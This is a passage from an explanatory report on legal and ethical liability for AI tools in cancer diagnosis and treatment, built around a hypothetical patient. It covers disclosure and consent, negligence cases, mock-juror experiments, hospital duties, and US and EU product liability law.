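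One of the newer, smaller surveys, *Oncologists' knowledge, attitudes and needs about artificial intelligence in clinical oncology* (Kaddu-Mulindwa, Mao and colleagues, 2026), invited all 42 oncologists and oncology trainees in Luxembourg, and 25 replied. Of those, 22 (88%) expected doctors to bear the main legal responsibility for AI errors. Even if all 17 who did not reply disagreed, the 22 would still be just over half of those invited.

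The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the Americans said who should be responsible, while the Luxembourg doctors said who they thought would be. Together, they suggest that oncologists want the makers of AI to be responsible for it but expect to be held responsible themselves.

Some doctors do not want to shift responsibility to the AI's maker. In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, several cancer professionals firmly believed that responsibility lay with them, and one said that an error is "always on the radiologist". In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, which was not specific to cancer, 38% of junior doctors held the clinician solely responsible when AI contributed to harm. Another 48% wanted the clinician to share responsibility with the hospital, the developer or both, and none blamed the developer alone.

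### What to tell the patient

The argument for telling Ruth about the software starts from autonomy, her right to make decisions about her own body. She can't weigh the board's advice properly without knowing that it depended partly on a software score.

The usual argument against telling patients about AI is that doctors don't list every instrument they use. In *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, a focus group study of health care in general, a bioinformatician asked whether a surgeon should need permission to use a particular type of suture, or have to disclose looking something up at night. Physicians in the study feared that compulsory disclosure would overwhelm patients and add paperwork. Of the 18 radiologists interviewed by Chupetlovska and colleagues, ten thought patients should be informed and able to consent. Five saw no need for disclosure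 if a radiologist reviews the result, since patients aren't told about other image processing either.

The comparison with sutures works for some of the tools used in Ruth's care. A clinician can see and correct the outlines of her heart and lungs, and knowing that a program drew the first version would hardly affect Ruth's choice about radiotherapy. The recurrence score is different because it was one of the reasons for her treatment, whereas a suture isn't a surgeon's reason for recommending an operation.

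A sensible test is therefore whether the information could change a reasonable patient's decision. By this test, Ruth's oncologist should tell her that software estimated her risk, that the score was decisive because her other results were borderline, and that the hospital has not checked whether the percentage is accurate for its own patients. Explaining this takes about a minute. For triage and outlining, a general notice in the screening invitation or on the hospital's website would be enough.

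Patients want to know that a person is in charge at least as much as they want technical detail. In *Artificial intelligence in oncology*, Colliver, Parisini and colleagues (2026) surveyed 475 people in the UK, 85% of them current or former cancer patients. Of those surveyed, 84% said they would find AI more acceptable if they were assured that health professionals would stay involved, and 61% if they were given a clear explanation of how it works. About a third were unsure about AI assistance in their diagnosis or unwilling to accept it. People who volunteer for an online survey about AI may have stronger views than most patients.

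### Consent and refusal

Telling a patient about a tool is different from asking permission to use it. Ruth must consent to chemotherapy anyway, and if her oncologist has explained the score's role, she already knows about the software when she does. Asking her to sign separately for each of the five tools would add little, and she would probably stop reading the forms.

Consent to the use of an AI tool matters more when nobody has shown that the tool works. In *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer*, a study from Northern Ireland, a member of the public thought that patients should have a choice while hospitals were still testing the software, but not once it had been shown to work. This view is close to the usual distinction between research and routine care. Hospitals that followed it would have to ask permission fairly often, because few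 tools have evidence of benefit to patients.

Ruth needs to know how reliable the score is and what follows from it more than how the network calculated it, as with aspirin in London's argument. Cano Abadía and Goisauf report that some researchers doubt informed consent is possible at all when nobody can follow how a tool reaches its result, but that standard seems too strict.

Whether Ruth may refuse the software is a harder question. The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients should be able to withdraw from AI diagnosis and treatment planning. Their reasons include the doctor's role in helping patients act on their own values, the systems' bias and opacity, and reasonable worries about AI's effects on society. The obvious objection is that a patient can't demand worse care or a larger share of the staff's time.

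How much a refusal costs depends on the tool:

- **Recurrence score.** The board can decide without it, as boards did before such tools existed, so a refusal costs the hospital nothing.
- **Organ outlines.** A clinician can draw them by hand, but that can take hours instead of minutes. The hospital might reasonably say that she would have to wait.
- **Screening triage.** Two radiologists can read one woman's mammogram without software. If a fifth of women refused, a programme that had cut its staff might not be able to cope.

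Ruth also has to be given the choice before the software runs, because once her oncologist has seen "high risk", nobody can be sure that result won't influence the advice.

### Laws on disclosure and explanation

Ordinary consent law barely addresses software. The UK Supreme Court ruled in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant. A patient could argue that an AI score's unreliability is a material risk, but the case was about the risks of childbirth. The law professor Glenn Cohen concluded in 2020 that US doctors would generally not be liable for not telling patients that AI had helped them form a recommendation.

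Some newer laws deal with AI or automated decisions directly:

| Law | What it requires | Does it cover Ruth's score? |
|---|---|---|
| Texas Senate Bill 1188, from September 2025 | Practitioners who use AI for diagnosis, including treatment recommendations based on the medical record, must tell their patients | Probably |
| Texas House Bill 149, from January 2026 | Providers must disclose AI used in relation to a health service or treatment, normally by the day it begins | Possibly, but the notice is worded for AI that patients interact with |
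| California Assembly Bill 3030, from January 2025 | Clinical messages to patients written by generative AI must carry a notice, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them | No |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | People can get meaningful information about the logic of significant decisions made solely by automated means | Usually not, because doctors make the decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | People can get an explanation of an AI system's role in certain significant decisions | No, because it leaves out systems that are high-risk only as medical devices |

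The GDPR's rules on automated decisions could apply to more decisions than the table suggests. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning might apply to a tumour board that gave chemotherapy to everyone with a score above 15% without considering anything else. It probably would not apply to Ruth's board, which considered the rest of her case.

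Neither Texas law requires the doctor to get the patient's consent or to offer care without the software. Senate Bill 1188 also doesn't specify what the doctor must tell the patient. A general line about AI in Ruth's admission papers might satisfy it, even if nobody told her that a score had tipped the decision towards chemotherapy.

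## When are the clinician or the hospital legally at fault?

Ruth's chemotherapy left her fingers permanently numb, and she would not have had the treatment if her tumour had been outlined correctly. To win damages for negligence, she would have to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached that duty, and so caused her harm. Each point has to be more likely than not.

Duty and harm are easy to show, because doctors owe a duty to their patients and numbness is an injury. Breach is harder to show because the clinician must have fallen below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent clinician would do in the circumstances. A decision can therefore be wrong without being negligent. Ruth's case was borderline, and many competent oncologists would have recommended chemotherapy. She would have a better claim against the radiologist if the outline visibly included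 healthy tissue and a competent radiologist would have corrected it.

She would then have to show that the correct outline would have changed the advice. If the hospital still has her scan and the same version of the software, an expert could correct the outline, run the predictor again and get 8%. If the maker has since replaced that version, it may be impossible to repeat the calculation.

Claims over missed cancers often fail on causation. In the English case *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor wrongly told a man that a lump under his arm was harmless. The delay cut his chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim because prompt treatment would probably not have cured him either. Many US states would let such a patient recover some damages for the lost chance.

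### Eight cases

In 2019 the US law scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen classified cases of AI treatment advice by whether the advice is standard, whether it is right, and whether the doctor follows it. Their example was the dose of a chemotherapy drug for a woman with ovarian cancer. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) later based an experiment on this example in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, using a standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks and a non-standard dose of 4,500 mg.

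| Tool recommends | Advice is | Doctor | Patient gets | Result | Doctor probably liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 mg | Right | Follows | 900 mg | No harm | No |
| 900 mg | Right | Rejects | 4,500 mg | Harm | Yes |
| 900 mg | Wrong | Follows | 900 mg | Harm | No |
| 900 mg | Wrong | Rejects | 4,500 mg | No harm | No |
| 4,500 mg | Right | Follows | 4,500 mg | No harm | No |
| 4,500 mg | Right | Rejects | 900 mg | Harm | No |
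| 4,500 mg | Wrong | Follows | 4,500 mg | Harm | Yes |
| 4,500 mg | Wrong | Rejects | 900 mg | No harm | No |

In the table, the doctor is liable only when the patient gets 4,500 mg and it harms her, whatever the tool advised. According to Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, Price and colleagues concluded that the legally safest use of AI is as a "confirmatory tool" for decisions doctors would make anyway.

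That gives doctors a reason to ignore the advice that could help patients most. Suppose the tool recommends 4,500 mg for 100 women and is right about 90 of them. A doctor who always follows it harms ten women and could face ten successful claims, while one who always rejects it harms 90 but has a good defence against any claim they bring.

The answers change once doctors accept the tool as part of normal care, but probably not all at the same time. US courts usually protect a doctor who follows the practice of a "respectable minority" of the profession. Once enough oncologists rely on the tool, a doctor who gives the 4,500 mg it recommends could use that defence even if the advice proves wrong. A doctor who still gives 900 mg could also use the defence while a respectable minority keeps to the old dose. Rejecting good advice would become legally risky only after that minority support has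 gone. This could happen early for one drug and never for another, depending on clinical guidelines and what competent doctors do in practice.

The table is less useful for imaging, which often has no fixed standard answer like 900 mg. The standard of care requires a radiologist to read the scan competently and act on what a competent reader would find suspicious. If an ordinary radiologist would have recalled the patient, missing the tumour is probably a breach, whether the software flagged the scan, cleared it or was switched off.

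### Must an English doctor defer to a better machine?

Under the English case *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must have a logical basis. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that doctors do not have a duty to defer to a machine just because it statistically outperforms the average physician. Some scholars, however, expect malpractice law to require the use of machines that are demonstrably better than human diagnosticians.

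One reason not to legally require doctors to follow an AI tool is that, if the tool did worse for a minority group, the requirement would harm those patients while benefiting everyone else. Another is that doctors rarely have the information to judge whether the tool suits a particular patient.

Berz adds that a tool that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor. But the standard of care is objective, so if competent radiologists all took a certain precaution, one radiologist's unusual skill would be a poor excuse for skipping it. Berz's point seems more relevant to causation, where a court has to decide whether using the tool would have changed the result.

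Berz argues that a doctor has a duty to use a tool only if it has regulatory approval, a body such as NICE endorses it, and there is enough information about its purpose, data and limits. A doctor who then declines to use it should have to explain why. Unease alone is not enough, but the doctor could give a good reason, such as that the patient refused or that her case fell outside what the tool was built for. A duty to follow a particular output also requires that the tool suit the patient and that the doctor can understand, in clinical terms, why it gave that output.

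Few cancer imaging tools would meet this framework's requirements. NICE recommended more research before routine use of software that looks for lung cancer on GP patients' chest X-rays, so a radiologist who disagreed with that software would not be going against an endorsed tool. The requirement to understand the output is also a weak safeguard if heat maps and Shapley values can satisfy it, as Berz suggests, because the evidence that they help doctors spot errors is poor. But no English court has yet adopted this framework, and a judge could give accuracy more weight.

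A doctor can also be negligent without having a duty to defer to the software. In *Marriott v West Midlands* (1999), the courts found it indefensible for a GP not to refer a man with a head injury to hospital, although the risk of a serious problem was small. In the earlier ultrasound example, the radiologist thought Ruth's patch harmless, the software flagged it, and her probability of cancer was 17%. A court could ask whether any logical body of opinion would leave that risk uninvestigated when a needle biopsy could show whether she had cancer, without deciding whether the radiologist or the software was the better reader.

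A doctor can also be negligent for following an AI tool's output. Berz imagines a tool that fails to flag a brain tumour, so the doctor orders no further tests and treatment comes too late. If NICE had recommended the tool, relying on it would normally count as reasonable practice. That defence weakens if the doctor used the tool outside its stated purpose, ignored symptoms that suggested a tumour, or relied on a result that the heat map contradicted. It also weakens if the stakes were high and the output came with no discernible reason.

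The case may then depend on what records exist. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), an employer had not taken the noise measurements it was obliged to take, so the court treated the injured worker's evidence more favourably. Berz thinks that judges could do the same to a hospital that failed to keep an AI tool's outputs. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), however, the court declined to hold a missing call log against the defendant, because nobody had a duty to keep it. In the EU, a planned duty to keep AI logs would strengthen the argument for holding missing logs against a hospital, but only for as long as the hospital has to keep them.

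### How mock jurors judge doctors

In the United States, a jury may decide whether a doctor was negligent. Tobia and colleagues tested whether ordinary people would judge the dosing cases as Price and colleagues expected. In March 2020 they recruited about 2,000 US adults online. Each read one version in which the patient came to harm, then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating means less risk of liability. The analysis excludes the third or so of finishers who failed comprehension checks, leaving 1,356 people. Including those who failed did not change the result.

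*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians stood in for the independent medical experts whom German courts usually appoint, and whose opinions often decide the case.

| Tool's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
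|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 mg, followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| 900 mg, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| 4,500 mg, followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| 4,500 mg, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

Jurors gave the tool's advice more weight than it has in the eight-case analysis. In 2020, they judged a doctor who followed the advice and gave a harmful 4,500 mg dose less harshly than one who rejected it and gave the standard dose. In the later samples, the ratings of the two doctors were close. Tacconelli and colleagues call them statistically equivalent, but their test allows a difference of up to half a standard deviation, so a modest preference could remain.

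Both papers conclude that malpractice law need not deter doctors from using AI, but that may be too optimistic for doctors who follow non-standard advice from it. Expert witnesses would tell a real jury that 4,500 mg was five times the usual dose. If a doctor clearly gave the standard dose, a judge might dismiss the claim before jurors could criticise the doctor for rejecting the tool's advice.

### When the software saw what the radiologist missed

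In 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues ran the experiment most relevant to imaging, described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). More than 1,300 laypeople considered cases in which a radiologist had missed either bleeding in the brain of a stroke patient or a lung cancer in a patient who died after a delay in treatment. Participants were asked only whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. A "no" counted as siding with the patient.

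The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. One did not mention AI. In two, the AI had also found nothing, and one of these included its false omission rate, the share of scans cleared by the AI that do contain the abnormality. In the other two, the AI had found the abnormality, and one of these included its false discovery rate of 50%, meaning half of its alarms were false.

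In the brain bleed case, the radiologist missed the bleed in every version. Just over 56% of jurors sided with the patient when there was no AI. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50% did, but only about a third did if they knew the false omission rate. When the AI had found the bleed, nearly three-quarters sided with the patient. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) reports that jurors were also harsher in the cancer case when the AI had found the abnormality, and that they were less likely to side with the patient if they knew the false discovery rate.

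A 50% false discovery rate is not unusual, and the software in the ultrasound example had about the same rate. A lawyer defending a radiologist would want to tell the jury the software's rate, but could do so only if the maker or hospital had measured it.

Fear of being held liable for ignoring a flag could also change how radiologists work. In the London screening study, readers overruled the software on 93 women who had cancer. In routine care, each of those women's files would show that readers had overruled a correct flag. But the great majority of the flags that readers overruled were wrong, so radiologists who stopped overruling them to protect themselves would recall thousands of healthy women. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported in November on research that points to the same danger.

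Software can reduce a radiologist's total liability even if it increases liability per mistake. Suppose a radiologist misses 25 cancers without software, every patient sues, and juries decide as they did in the experiment's brain bleed case. The radiologist loses 14 cases. Now suppose software flags 15 of those cancers, and the radiologist accepts ten of the flags and dismisses five. The radiologist still misses 15 cancers, including ten that the software also missed. At the experiment's rates, the radiologist loses about nine cases.

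### Reading the scan twice

The same group then tested whether the order of reading matters. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes an online experiment in which 282 people judged the case of a 50-year-old emergency patient who had a brain CT. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist first read it alone and then again with the AI. After the single reading, 106 of 142 people (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) after the double reading (AJMC, 2026). With samples this small, the true difference could be anywhere from about 11 to 33 percentage points.

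A double reading, in which a radiologist reads a scan alone and then with AI, could make a hospital's radiologists easier to defend without helping patients. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that reading chest X-rays alone first improved diagnosis. It is also unknown whether a double reading protects a radiologist from liability when both the radiologist and the AI miss an abnormality.

None of these experiments had participants hear rival experts, receive a judge's instructions on the law or deliberate with others, as real jurors would. Most US malpractice claims settle, though both sides bargain with a likely verdict in mind. In England a judge decides clinical negligence claims without a jury, so laypeople's reactions are a poor guide there. The experiments also start from a patient who was harmed, so they cannot show how often following or rejecting a tool causes harm. A doctor's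 total risk depends at least as much on that frequency as on how jurors react.

### The hospital's exposure

A hospital is generally liable for the negligence of its employees at work. Many doctors in US hospitals are independent contractors, but the hospital may still be liable if it presented the doctor as its own and the patient relied on that. In England, patients normally claim against the NHS trust that runs the hospital, not the individual doctor.

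A hospital can also be at fault if it chooses a tool carelessly, installs it on unsuitable scanners, fails to train staff or ignores signs of drift. The maker of a triage tool may have no evidence that a low score can be treated as an all-clear. If managers let radiologists use it that way, a patient whose cancer was missed on an unread scan could blame the managers as well as the radiologist. In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, patients alleged that the hospital harmed them by failing to update the software on a surgical microscope. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) notes that such claims can proceed as ordinary negligence rather than medical malpractice.

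US courts have not settled how much testing they expect of a hospital. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, a case about jaw implants, a New Mexico court refused to make the hospital automatically liable for a defective product. It left open whether the hospital should have investigated the implants, and observed that an investigation would add little if it only repeated the FDA's work with less data. That argument is weaker for imaging software, because the FDA cannot check how a tool performs with each hospital's scanners and patients.

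Mello and Guha advise hospitals to match their monitoring to each tool's liability risk. They assess that risk by how likely errors are, whether someone will catch them, how much harm they could do, and how likely an injured patient is to win compensation. The last factor can conflict with patient safety. A wrong recurrence score from Ruth's predictor can lead to needless chemotherapy, and nobody can catch the error by looking at the scan. Both are strong reasons to monitor the tool closely. But hardly any patient could prove that her score was wrong, so a hospital that thought only about lawsuits would monitor the tool less closely than it should.

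Hospitals can shift some of the cost of liability to developers by contract. Mello and Guha suggest that developers pay for errors in the output and hospitals pay for poor installation or misuse. They think hospitals are in a good position to bargain because many developers are competing for their business.

*Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws that would also shield physicians when AI that they used as intended injures a patient. Under the association's policy, an institution that requires staff to use a particular AI product should be responsible for any resulting harmful errors. It seems fair to hold a hospital responsible for a tool that its doctors could not refuse. Protecting doctors is riskier, because using a tool as intended usually includes checking its output, and a law that protected radiologists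 who barely glanced at the scan would give them one less reason to examine it carefully.

### The US anti-discrimination rule

A hospital can also violate federal anti-discrimination law even if no patient is injured. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, including nearly all US hospitals. A 2024 rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", from paper flowcharts to AI. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use inputs that measure one of those characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each. The rule does not ban such inputs, which often have a medical purpose.

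ArteraAI Breast uses the patient's age, so a hospital would have to investigate it. Ruth's predictor uses only her MRI and pathology results, so the duty to search for inputs such as age may not cover it. The general ban still applies, and some models can infer race from an image without anyone entering it. A hospital that checked only the list of inputs could therefore miss a tool that works badly for one group, so comparing the tool's results across groups would be a better test. Hospitals will also have less help after December 28, 2026, when the federal requirement to display a predictive tool's source attributes ends.

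Whether a hospital has made a reasonable effort depends partly on its size and resources and on what the tool's maker told it about possible discrimination. The health department's civil rights office enforces the rule, and a hospital that refuses to comply can ultimately lose federal funding. An injured patient who wants compensation would usually still have to prove negligence.

### Cases so far

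No court anywhere appears to have published a judgment on whether a clinician or hospital was negligent in using AI to diagnose or treat cancer. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 US court cases and found 51 decisions on physical injuries involving AI or other software, some of them outside health care. The closest to the situations in this section is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* (2023), which concerned heart screening. A program classified a young adult with a family history of congenital heart defects as "normal", and the patient died weeks later. The court let the claim against the physicians go to trial on the argument that they should have scrutinised the result or reached the right answer themselves.

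CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (July 2026) describes a lawsuit over health advice that a member of the public got from a chatbot. The defendant is the chatbot's maker rather than a clinician or hospital.

NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the NHS in England, has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor, according to a September 2026 article by Daniel Sokol (cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*). In June, NHS Resolution was drafting guidance on AI liability, Pulse reported. The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors, had just argued that doctors should not automatically bear liability for a tool that someone else developed, supplied or implemented, according to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*.

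Doctors can also be reported to their professional regulator. The General Medical Council received eight complaints about doctors' alleged misuse of AI in 2025 and six more in the first half of 2026, according to the health service magazine HSJ. Of the 2025 complaints, six went no further than triage and two led to investigations.

The small number of court cases is a poor measure of how many patients have been harmed. A missed cancer may take years to be discovered, and a claim takes years more. Settlements are often confidential. To bring a claim over the software, a patient also has to know that it was used, and her notes may contain only the radiologist's conclusion. Sokol advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected a tool's recommendation, and to give a reason other than that the tool produced it. Such a note would help a careful doctor in court. It would also give a patient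 like Ruth her first evidence that the software had produced a score, which she could then question.

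## When is the maker liable for a faulty tool?

To succeed in a claim against her clinicians or hospital, Ruth must show that somebody was careless. Her claim against the maker of the outlining program could be different, because product liability depends on whether the product was defective. In principle, a maker can lose even if its staff took every reasonable care.

US law recognises three kinds of defect:

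- A design defect is a flaw in the plan of the product, so every copy has it. A network that learned almost entirely from white patients might have one.
- A manufacturing defect makes one copy differ from the plan, such as a file that became corrupted while the maker was preparing it for delivery.
- A warning defect is a missing or inadequate warning or instruction, for instance if the maker never told hospitals that it hadn't tested the program on women under 50.

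US courts developed strict product liability in the 1960s for physical goods, because injured buyers could rarely prove that a manufacturer had been careless. Software fits these rules badly. Its copies are normally identical, so manufacturing defects are rare, and the maker can change it years after the sale. Flaws are also hard to define, since a tool can miss cancers even when it works as its maker intended. In claims about design or warnings, many US courts in practice ask whether the maker could reasonably have made the product safer, which is close to the test for negligence.

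### Obstacles in the United States

Ruth would first have to persuade a court that the program is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a book to identify wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the information in the book was not a product, but suggested that software might be one if it failed to produce the result it was designed for. Most courts have since been reluctant to apply product liability to health care software, reasoning that the software only advises the doctor, who makes the decision.

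That reasoning is weak for a recurrence score, which no doctor can check against the scan. There are signs of change outside medicine. In 2025, after a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a Character.AI chatbot proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design. Ruth could also point out that the FDA regulates medical devices but not doctors' services, so a program with FDA clearance looks more like a product.

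The next obstacle is the learned intermediary rule, which courts developed for prescription drugs. It allows a maker to warn the doctor instead of the patient, because the doctor knows the patient and can weigh the risk. If the manual says the program tends to include healthy tissue around small tumours, the maker has probably done enough, even if Ruth never heard about it. She can argue that the warning was inadequate, but she must also show that a better one would have changed her treatment, so her claim could fail if the radiologist testified that he never reads manuals.

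The rule makes less sense when the doctor can't act on the warning. An oncologist can't use a warning that "accuracy may vary between scanners" to judge whether one patient's score is reliable, and the manual may have gone only to the radiology department's IT staff. Courts have not settled how the rule applies to software like this.

Many states also require proof of a reasonable alternative design, one that would have reduced the risk at an acceptable cost. For a brake pedal, an engineer can draw a better design. Because nobody can point to the faulty weight in a neural network, an expert may have to retrain the model, which can help some patients and harm others. Suppose the current version misses 100 of 1,000 cancers. A retrained version finds 30 of those but misses ten that the current version finds, so it misses 80 in all. A patient whose cancer was missed would have to show that the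 retrained version is better overall and that it would have found her cancer.

Expert work of this kind is expensive, although US plaintiffs can demand a maker's internal documents and data before trial. Plaintiffs may find it easier to propose a safeguard around the network than a better network. For example, a program could refuse scans from any scanner its maker hasn't tested it on.

The last obstacle is pre-emption, the rule that federal law overrides state-law claims that would impose different or additional safety requirements on a medical device. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this blocks most claims over a device with premarket approval, because the FDA has reviewed the safety of that device. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed claims over a pacemaker that came to market through 510(k), a process concerned with equivalence rather than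 safety.

Most cancer imaging software is cleared through 510(k), so pre-emption usually gives its maker little protection. When the FDA moved mammogram detection software out of class III in 2020, makers of newer products got an easier route to market but lost a strong defence against lawsuits.

The Supreme Court has not decided whether the protection of *Riegel* extends to devices granted De Novo. Clairity Breast and Mammo Risk both predict breast cancer from mammograms, but only Clairity's maker could argue that its De Novo review qualifies for that protection. The maker of a device cleared through 510(k) may still have a defence if the FDA has set detailed requirements for that type of device. In *Papike v. Tambrands* (1997), a federal appeals court rejected a claim for stronger warnings on tampons, a class II device, because federal rules already specified what the warnings had to contain.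 Some types of radiology software also have labelling requirements, though these are often less specific.

### What contracts can shift

An indemnity is a promise to repay someone else's losses. Suppose a patient wins $1 million from a hospital because of an error in the software. If the maker has given the hospital an unlimited indemnity, the maker repays the full $1 million. If the contract caps the maker's liability at one year's licence fee of $80,000, the hospital bears the other $920,000.

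An indemnity's exclusions matter as much as its cap. If it excludes "unsupported equipment", it could become worthless when the hospital upgrades its scanner. The contract should therefore state who tests the tool after an upgrade and how quickly the maker must approve the new equipment.

A small company may also be unable to pay damages, so hospitals can require it to carry insurance. Digital Diagnostics, which sells software that diagnoses diabetic eye disease, carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for injuries its system causes. An insurer that sells such a policy has a reason to examine the evidence for the tool.

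Ruth signed none of these contracts, so they don't bind her. They determine which company bears the loss if she wins, but they don't make her claim any easier to win.

### The new European rules

Patients in the European Union can rely on a new Product Liability Directive (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, *on liability for defective products and repealing Council Directive 85/374/EEC*, 2024) for products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. A correction changed the date from December 9, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Older products stay under the 1985 rules, although an update that substantially changes a tool can bring it under the new ones.

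The Directive explicitly counts software as a product, whether a hospital installs it or uses it over the internet, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. If the maker is outside the EU, the patient can claim against its importer or authorised representative instead. A hospital that builds its own tool can also count as a manufacturer.

The only test for a defect is whether the product lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider, among other things, the product's ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effects of other products used with it, which would include a scanner. A maker can't escape liability just by listing every conceivable side effect, so a warning in the manual protects it less than it might under the American rule on warning doctors.

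Foreseeable use includes some kinds of misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. A patient could argue that automation bias is just as foreseeable, since researchers have measured it in experiments with radiologists and the AI Act names it.

Makers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The Directive removes this defence when the defect was caused by software, an update or a missing safety update within the maker's control. The maker has control for as long as it can supply updates. It also remains liable if the tool learns harmful behaviour after the sale.

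The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. But once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the Directive allows the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who sees a document. It can also require the maker to present technical evidence in an understandable form. For Ruth, this might mean a summary of how often the outlining program had included healthy tissue in tests.

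The other help comes from presumptions, which the maker can try to rebut:

| What the patient shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The maker failed to disclose evidence it had to disclose | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction caused the harm | The product was defective |
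| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last row matters most for imaging AI. The Directive's introduction lists machine learning and innovative medical devices as examples of complexity, and a patient can show that proof is too difficult without explaining how the AI works. "Likely" is meant to be a lower standard than the high degree of probability that many national courts require.

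Makers still have a development risk defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. Member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. Covington (2025) lists Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden among the countries keeping it, while Finland's draft law leaves it out. The defence would be weak for errors caused by a change of scanner, because researchers have published on that problem for years.

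Time limits could be a bigger problem for patients who are given recurrence scores. A patient has three years to sue after she learns, or should have learned, of the injury, the defect and who is liable. Her right to claim normally ends ten years after the product went on the market. If a tool had been on the market for three years when it scored her, and her cancer returned eight years later, she would be a year too late. The ten-year limit rises to 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear, but a court would have to decide whether a late recurrence counts as such an injury.

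### Late national laws and a withdrawn proposal

Member states had until December 9, 2026 to write the Directive into national law. By Reed Smith's count in August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven were at an earlier stage, and five had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on October 8, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), but Austria still had no government bill before parliament on December 4. In Italy, a parliamentary committee was still hearing experts on the draft decree in mid-September (Radio Radicale, *Commissione Giustizia della Camera*, 2026).

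A delay can hurt patients because a directive does not by itself create duties for private companies. In a country without a new law, a patient would have to rely on the old one, which judges must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can. She might also be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay. The finished laws may also differ between countries. Reed Smith points out that the Finnish and Swedish drafts appear to make it easier to show that proof is excessively difficult, and that courts may have to decide whether the Directive allows this.

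The Directive leaves claims for carelessness to national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make some of those claims easier. It would have let courts order makers and users of high-risk AI systems to disclose information about them, and presume in some cases that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so a patient who blames her hospital for using a tool badly depends on her country's rules on evidence and proof. Some of these rules are fairly favourable to patients. German law, for example, presumes an error when the harm came from a risk the provider could fully control.

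National governments can fill other gaps. An Italian draft decree would let people harmed by AI claim directly against an insurer but would not make insurance compulsory, according to NT+ Diritto's *Danni da intelligenza artificiale* (2026).

In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). One Green member compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay. For physical injuries, the Product Liability Directive already treats software much like the charger. But the AI Act can't replace liability rules. As *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) explains, safety rules try to prevent harm, while liability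 rules compensate people after it has happened. The strongest reason to revive the proposal for AI liability rules is to protect patients when the hospital, rather than the maker, was at fault.

### A wrong score after a scanner upgrade

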